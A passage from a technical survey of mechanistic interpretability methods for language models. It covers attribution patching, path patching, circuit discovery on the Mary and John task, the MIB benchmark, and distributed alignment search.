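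They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of Mary and John prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale.

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution → relevance | Residual stream, attribution → relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

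The gains for attention outputs were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 small relevance patching did slightly worse there (0.962 against 0.979). The last row is the most worrying for large models. The rules that nearly match exact patching in the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 do much worse in a related 7-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they give little reason to assume that the results for GPT-2 carry over to a frontier model.

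A fourth repair, from June 2026, adds the next term of the mathematical expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the change in activation as δ = a′ − a and estimate the effect as

∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes. H is far too large to build, but an extra backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. A multi-step version splits the patch into several smaller steps and corrects each one.

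They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On factual recall in the same model, it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7% even with five steps. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and raised the error on the Mary and John task from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. The correction also does little for a badly saturated function. In the sigmoid example, it moves the estimate from −0.015 to only −0.059, because the curve is still almost flat near 6.

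The amount of computation is a bigger problem. The correction needs a separate calculation for each head, so it gives up the main advantage of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the single-step version and ten for the five-step version. An exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass, so there seems to be little reason to approximate the effect instead of measuring it. They show that the correction takes less computation than integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. EAP-IG avoids that computation by sharing its runs among all connections.

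Their work is more useful as a warning about what gradients miss. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it.

### Variation from prompt to prompt

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, and the result depends on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each connection's score varies between prompts in GPT-2 small, using the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. This ratio was often close to 0.5 for exact patching and often above 1 for EAP.

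The number of prompts needed grows with the square of this ratio. Reducing the standard error of an average to 10% of the mean takes (0.5/0.1)² = 25 prompts when the ratio is 0.5, and 100 when it is 1. The exact scores vary because a connection can matter more for one sentence than for another, not because of measurement error.

Méloux and colleagues then tested how this variation affects whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and reran the search on each one. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections with that overlap would share about 14. Circuits overlapped more when the prompts were freshly generated (about 0.79) or paraphrased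 (about 0.80).

The two models with a billion parameters gave less stable results than GPT-2 small. Changing the method could disrupt the results even more. In one of the larger models, averaging the scores differently and using a different kind of patch left an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten connections, so a few borderline connections could change the overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

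Some of the sensitivity comes from the choice of corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted prompts by looking for patterns that the gradients share across paraphrases. They report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on two small models. It is too early to say whether this works on larger models.

### Confirming the results with exact patches

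Researchers usually screen sites with gradients and confirm the results with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues rank the sites by estimated effect, then patch them one by one from the top. In the hypothetical large model, checking the top 1,000 sites takes 1,000 forward passes instead of 96 million.

The number of checks needed depends on the task and on how accurate the results have to be. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) counted how many of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B a researcher must patch exactly, starting from the top of the gradient ranking, before the total error falls to 1% of the total effect.

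| Task | Exact checks per layer | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 32 | 0.2% |
| Mary and John | 2,416 | 17% |
| Factual completion | 5,664 | 40% |

Finding the most important neurons is much easier than measuring every neuron's effect accurately. In the time needed for 256 checks per layer, ordinary checking from the top identified nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

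Exact checks can also improve the estimates for unchecked sites. On a single prompt, many of the gradient's errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore use part of the 256 checks on a sample spread evenly across high-ranked and low-ranked neurons, find the median error, and add it to every unchecked estimate. This lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time for checks alone. For the Mary and John task, it brought the error below 1% about eight times faster, but for factual completion the error stopped falling at 1.2%. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 checks cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the method reduced the error by 14 to 18%.

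The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the top-ranked neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is also risky. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% for factual completion but raised it by 52% for the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Checking the sites with the highest gradient scores first can still miss important sites that the gradient wrongly scored near zero. To estimate how large the missed effects could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining sites. For each site, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain it with that of the groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest undiscovered effect at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. This assumes that the effects of different sites roughly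 add up, which is untrue of backup components. Noising one head at a time can miss these components even when every patch is exact.

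## Assembling a circuit and testing it

Scores for single components do not identify a circuit, because a circuit also includes the connections between them. Suppose that patching either head A or a later head B changes the answer. A may affect the output only through B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements, because a change to A reaches everything after it. Path patching can distinguish them by changing only what one component sends to another.

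### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their 2022 study of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The method uses the original sentence and a second prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". To test the path from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver (a later head's input, or the final residual stream), a researcher does the following:

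1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the second prompt and hold every other head at its saved original output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. The MLPs still recompute, so a route through them counts as direct. If the logit difference falls sharply in the last run, the path matters for the task.

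### The circuit for the Mary and John task

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
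| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first ("went") |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first testing the direct path from each head to the logits. Changing three heads lowered the logit difference a lot, and changing two others raised it. The first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name through each head's weights and converted the result into scores over the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20%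 for an average head.

Since a name mover will copy any name, something has to steer it towards "Mary". A head's query determines where it attends, so Wang and colleagues next tested paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that stood out. When they changed what all four heads send, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

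The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position where that name first appeared. To measure each signal, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that altered one signal and kept the other. Inverting the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred "John". Replacing the name signal with that of an unrelated name only lowered it to 2.45. A simple sum describes all six combinations that they tried:

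logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is inverted. The name variable is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 when the signal is inverted. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The last step was to trace the position signal to its source. Path patching traced it to the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John", and from the induction heads to the previous-token heads. Replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered name positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name without moving it caused less than 8% of that drop.

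If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentences were about John instead, the share fell to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

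### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but unrelated names. This removes information about who receives the drink but preserves the grammar. They then applied three tests.

Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the behaviour while using 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. However, the experiment left every MLP running. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information about the names moves between positions, but not everything the model needs for the task.

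Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same heads. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Removing that circuit's heads exposes the omission, because the claimed circuit is now empty and the model still works. With F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads in C, the incompleteness score is

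| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

and it should be small for every choice of K. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

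The minimality test checks whether the circuit needs each of its heads. Removing a head may have little effect because other heads do the same job, so the test may first remove some of those others. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 10 of layer 8 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

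The results also show that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But random knockouts were enough to show that the reduced circuit was incomplete.

### Heads that compensate for removed ones

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight heads that had contributed little now contributed more, and one of the negative heads began to help. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

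Self-repair distorts any ranking that comes from patching components separately. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small by noising. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate for the name movers but not the other way round. The researchers then repeated the test while holding samples of later heads at their clean values, so those heads could not compensate. The name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

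The first set of numbers predicts what happens if someone removes the name movers and lets the rest of the model respond, while the second better describes what the name movers do in an undisturbed run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a search method called JuntaLearner. It patches whole sets of attention heads, adjusts the probability of choosing each head according to the results, and gradually shrinks the sets. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and smaller ones help separate the heads that matter from the rest. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of candidate heads.

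They also propose two measures that complement faithfulness. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit itself, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. In an invented example, removing a circuit destroys 90% of the model's ability on the Mary and John task and 40% of its ability on other tasks. The circuit's kill score is 0.9, but its net score is 0.5 because other tasks also use many of its heads. On five tasks in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, JuntaLearner's circuits scored higher on both measures than those from gradient methods, and at least as high as those from exact patching of single heads.

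### Searching by removing connections

Tracing paths by hand is slow. ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates that part of the work. It starts with the whole model as the candidate circuit and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it tries removing every incoming connection in turn by giving that connection its value from the corrupted prompt. The removal becomes permanent if

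KL(model, circuit without the connection) − KL(model, current circuit) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With τ = 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.05, for example, ACDC discards a connection whose removal raises the divergence to 0.055 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.08. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The rule limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so the finished circuit still needs a faithfulness test.

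ACDC's best-known success is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the set-up. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the Mary and John task, it did worse when it was set to preserve the logit difference than when it used KL divergence. In one case, the order in which it tested the connections changed the outcome.

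When two connections can replace each other, the order in which ACDC tests them determines which one it keeps. Removing the first does little damage, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second then does a lot of damage, so ACDC keeps it. Edge attribution patching doesn't depend on order, but it can still miss backup connections.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparing automated circuits with hand-made ones assumes the hand-made ones are right, but even the Mary and John circuit failed the hardest completeness test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, measures performance instead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports the results of a competition based on it. The benchmark includes the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of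 objects, and school science questions at two levels. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and each is tested only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate.

For each method, entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, or scores from which the organisers build the circuits. The organisers then test the circuits on prompts that the entrants have not seen. Faithfulness (f) is the share of the gap between clean and corrupted performance that the circuit preserves, as in the tests by Hanna and colleagues, with performance here measured by logit difference. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f across circuit sizes, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

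The two can favour different circuits. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. If f is 1.5, CPR rewards the excess and CMD penalises it. CMD is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to explain what the model actually does. These are some of the CMD scores from November 2025:

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | Harder science, Llama-3.1-8B |
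|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Stable-sign selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents the hybrid ensemble as the best entry overall at the time. The ensemble averages the scores of four methods, but it covered only the two smallest models. Stable-sign selection discards connections that help on some data samples and hurt on others. It did very well on the Mary and John task but poorly on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP was far better. On the easy tasks, the leading methods' scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. On the harder science questions, no method in the published results scored below 0.18.

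In an October 2026 comparison on the benchmark's public test prompts, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, on CMD, kill and net. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that Matryoshka Attribution's circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small considerably overshoots the full model, which raises the circuit's CPR. The 2025 scores come from the private test prompts, so they can't be ranked together with these results.

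The benchmark is also limited as a test of explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the benchmark's circuits are made of whole attention heads and MLPs, which are coarser units than neurons or learned features. CPR and CMD also weight a circuit with half of the model's connections as heavily as one with 1%, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that nearly every ranking recovers the behaviour at the larger size.

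### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit can score highly without being unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They sorted tokens into four sets by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed set. They then ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

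Circuits from different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on other bands, connections that appeared in only one band's circuit helped there too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of different computations. Even repeated runs on the same band returned different circuits that did the same thing.

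The tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They then removed components and confirmed that copying and recall used different ones. ACDC and the transfer tests found this difference. The result for word frequency is still limited because the circuits did not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the model could treat rare words differently at those levels.

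The way researchers evaluate circuits can hide this problem. Many keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, so the circuit they test is much larger than the one they found. Testing the larger circuit raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

Circuits that look different can perform the same function, so the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues measured between resampled circuits is less alarming in one respect. For the same reason, though, a diagram of one circuit does not show the only mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

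### Whether an effect survives a change upstream

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether a component's effect stays about the same when another component changes. Circuit diagrams also lead readers to assume that it does. For example, if patching a name mover lowers the logit difference by 0.5, a reader will expect about the same drop after someone changes an S-inhibition head.

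Patching only the later head, B, leaves the earlier head, A, at its clean output. If only A is patched, B recomputes its output using A's new one. Only joint patching, which sets both outputs at once, shows what B contributes when A has changed and B takes a value the researcher chooses.

Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A has output u and B has output v, and write 0 for a head's clean output. The four-point contrast is

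T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect, and the first is the same effect after A has changed. Suppose Y(0, 0) = 3 and Y(0, v) = 2.5, so patching B alone has an effect of −0.5. If Y(u, 0) = 1 and Y(u, v) = 0.9, the effect is −0.1 once A has changed, and T = −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4. If T is zero, changing A does not alter B's effect. Measuring T requires two runs that single-site patching leaves out, Y(u, 0) and Y(u, v).

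To see how much can stay hidden, summarise each head's output by a single number, a or b. Suppose that the connection is affine, meaning that B's recomputed value is b = ma + c, and that a₀ is A's clean value. Now add any multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

to a formula for the logit difference. The first factor is zero whenever A is clean, and the second is zero whenever B recomputes. The new formula therefore fits every single-site result exactly as well as the old one, but gives different answers when both heads change.

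Kadu and colleagues count the possibilities this leaves open if the true formula is a cubic polynomial. A cubic in two variables has 10 coefficients. Each single-site experiment moves along a line, where a cubic has four coefficients. The two lines share the clean point, so they give 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 constraints and leave three of the 10 dimensions, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and 5 × 4 − 4 = 16 constraints, which leaves 40 of the 56 dimensions, or 71.4%, undetermined.

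These percentages apply only to idealised affine connections and cubic formulas. If the connection is a softmax, as in attention, no polynomial interaction can be completely hidden from single-site patching. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching always gave some evidence of every cubic formula, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of those runs, the hidden interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching as under single-site patching.

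Some randomly chosen interactions also came close to a ratio of ten, so Kadu and colleagues compared the predicted interaction with 200 random ones in each run. The predicted interaction beat 95% of them in 180 runs. They had inspected these data before choosing the analysis. The ratio measures how easily an experiment could detect the interaction, not whether the model contains it.

The direct test is more reassuring. Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast for the paths from S-inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small, using 256 combinations of outputs in each of 31 runs. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence patterns, met both criteria for a small contrast in every pattern.

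The experiment shows that the two heads' contributions to the logits are nearly additive. Because it forces the name mover's output to chosen values, it does not test the S-inhibition head's main role in the circuit, which is to change what the name mover writes by changing its query. A comparison with four early heads that have no known role in the task was also inconclusive, because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The preregistered rules required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

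Fitting a cubic formula to single-site data also failed to recover the contrast. The fit's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. To learn how two heads combine, researchers have to patch both at once.

### A circuit for animacy

Most well-studied circuits handle mechanical tasks such as copying a name. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for one that handles a distinction in meaning. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can continue with an inanimate cause. They generated 20,000 such pairs with a language model, filtered them for plausibility, and kept 9,532 whose tokens line up in every model they tested.

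The task has no single right answer, so Punzo and colleagues scored each sentence by taking the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracting the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model succeeds on a pair if the score is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B succeeded on 45 to 50% of pairs. Punzo and colleagues then searched for circuits with EAP-IG, using only pairs on which the model succeeded, so the circuits do not explain its failures.

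Punzo and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the gap that closed when they denoised the circuit's connections. Denoising 1.74% of the connections in Qwen was enough to close 85% of the gap, compared with 7 to 13% in the other models. The circuits consist mostly of MLPs, and they describe them as larger and more spread out than the circuits for the Mary and John task.

They backed up the claim with several controls:

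- Random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower on faithfulness.
- Searches on three different samples of pairs gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0.
- Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did much less damage.
- Searching again after removing the circuit turned up no strong backup.

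The circuits did less well on the transfer tests. On passive sentences from another dataset, with the same list of nouns, the circuits in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma were still at least 70% accurate, but Qwen's fell to 33%, compared with 84% for the full model. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using names of people and things instead of common nouns, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models still scored between 84% and 94%.

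Qwen had the smallest circuit and one of the sharpest failures, so a compact circuit may simply fit its dataset more closely. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a robust circuit for this form of sentence completion, but not for animacy in general. Their "animate" nouns were all people, so the study does not cover animals.

### What to ask of a claimed circuit

Someone who claims to have found a circuit should provide:

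- the prompt pairs, the metric, and the level of detail (heads, connections or positions), because a different choice can produce a different circuit
- faithfulness with only the listed connections intact, next to the score of random circuits of the same size
- the damage from removing the circuit, both to the task and to unrelated tasks
- a search for backups after removing the circuit or parts of it
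- the overlap between circuits from repeated searches, and a test of each circuit on the others' prompts
- performance on new wordings and new answers that the full model can handle
- joint patches, if the explanation assumes that one component's effect stays the same when another changes

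## Testing whether a direction carries a named concept

Patching a whole head replaces its entire output. Wang and colleagues therefore had to write sentences that changed one signal and kept the other to separate the S-inhibition heads' position signal from their name signal. A more direct test is an interchange intervention on only the part of the activation that supposedly holds one variable of a proposed algorithm.

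### Comparing two numbers by hand

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and answers "yes" if x is larger. A causal model is an algorithm whose intermediate steps are named variables. The proposed causal model for this network stores x as A and y as B, and answers "yes" if A > B.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the task is to say whether the first number, A, is greater than the second. If the base is (3, 5) and the source is (8, 9), the answer to both is "no". Setting A in the base to its source value changes the comparison to 8 > 5, so the causal model predicts "yes". A patch that only copies the source's answer would give "no" and fail the test.

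Now invent a network with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.8x + 0.6y

h₂ = −0.6x + 0.8y

The network outputs "yes" when 0.2h₁ − 1.4h₂ is positive. This score equals x − y, so the network is always right. h₁ and h₂ are 5.4 and 2.2 on the base input, and 11.8 and 2.4 on the source input. Copying only h₁ from the source gives 0.2 × 11.8 − 1.4 × 2.2 = −0.72, and copying only h₂ gives −2.28, so the output stays "no" in both cases.

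The network stores x across both neurons, as 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, and y as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. Rotating the activations into these coordinates gives (3, 5) for the base and (8, 9) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (8, 5), and rotating back gives h₁ = 9.4 and h₂ = −0.8. The score becomes 3, and the network outputs "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

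| Base | Source | Predicted | After copying h₁ | After copying the x coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 8, 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 7, 2 | 1, 4 | no | yes | no |
| 6, 4 | 9, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 8 | 5, 3 | no | no | no |

The x coordinate has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and the neuron h₁ has an IIA of 0.5. Copying h₁ never changed the model's answer on the base input, so a patch that did nothing would also have scored 0.5, and an IIA score means little without this kind of baseline.

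### Learning the rotation

In a real model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it from many pairs of inputs. For each pair, DAS rotates both activations, copies chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and lets the model finish. It then adjusts the rotation to make the causal model's predicted answer more likely, and leaves the network's own weights alone. With a single direction v of length one, the patched activation is

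base + (v · source − v · base) v

In the worked example, v is (0.8, −0.6) and the patch adds 5v.

Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, (w = x) = (y = z), and DAS found a separate representation of each equality. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found what looked like a variable for the relation between the two words (a dog is a mammal). Closer analysis showed that it only stored the two words' identities together, so a representation can score 100% even when it is labeled with the wrong concept.

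Standard DAS also needs a manual search over the number of coordinates to swap, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, that could mean 1,024 separate searches. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed for larger models, learns the number as well. It gives coordinate k the weight

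weight(k) = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. Coordinates well inside the boundaries have weights near 1 and take the source's values, while those well outside keep the base's. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges. If b₂ is 100 and b₁ is far below it, coordinate 130 has a weight of about 0.05 when β is 10 and practically zero when β is 1.

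### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. In each prompt, they gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "Yes" if the amount fell inside the range and "No" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

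| Causal model | What it stores | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both boundaries | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Range | Both limits as a single item | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two boundary models beat their baselines by 0.36 or more, and the other two by only 0.10 and 0.12. Alpaca therefore seems to check the amount against the limits rather than measure its distance from the midpoint. The scores are the best across several layers, token positions and training runs, which makes all four models look better. The boundary checks appeared most clearly around layer 10, a token or two after the amount, and each took up 5 to 10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

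The transfer tests are stronger evidence. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. For the model with both boundaries, the IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False". Alpaca's task accuracy was 0.84 in both settings.

The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable entries, so it could fit accidental patterns. To check for this, Wu and colleagues ran the method on a model of the same design with random weights. The IIA reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on every transfer test. They expect accidental structure to be more common in very large models, which makes such tests more important as models grow.

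DAS starts from a named hypothesis, whereas sparse autoencoders learn features before anyone has named them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls starting from a hypothesis "what-then-where". DAS can only compare algorithms that a researcher has thought of, and an untested one might fit Alpaca just as well.

Later work has extended DAS to more kinds of behaviour, but less clearly to larger models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether models weigh the numbers and units of two quantities as separate cues. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama does arithmetic with cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searches each layer and token position separately for single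 directions that control grammar.

How well DAS works on frontier models is still an open question. The main obstacles are that every training step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, and that a researcher needs a causal model of the behaviour, which is much easier to write for price ranges than for an open-ended task. The size of the rotation is less of an obstacle. For a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, like that of A.X K2, a full rotation has about 51 million entries, and a single direction has only 7,168.

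### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can change the answer as predicted through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three neurons hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third neuron carries the input x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have replaced x, but the third neuron still holds 1. The output changed because the patch used the variation in the first neuron to activate the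 second.

This can easily happen in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so its output ignores changes along at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the Mary and John task to look for a direction that stores which name comes first. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which contributes little to the known circuit, and the residual stream after that layer. They then measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

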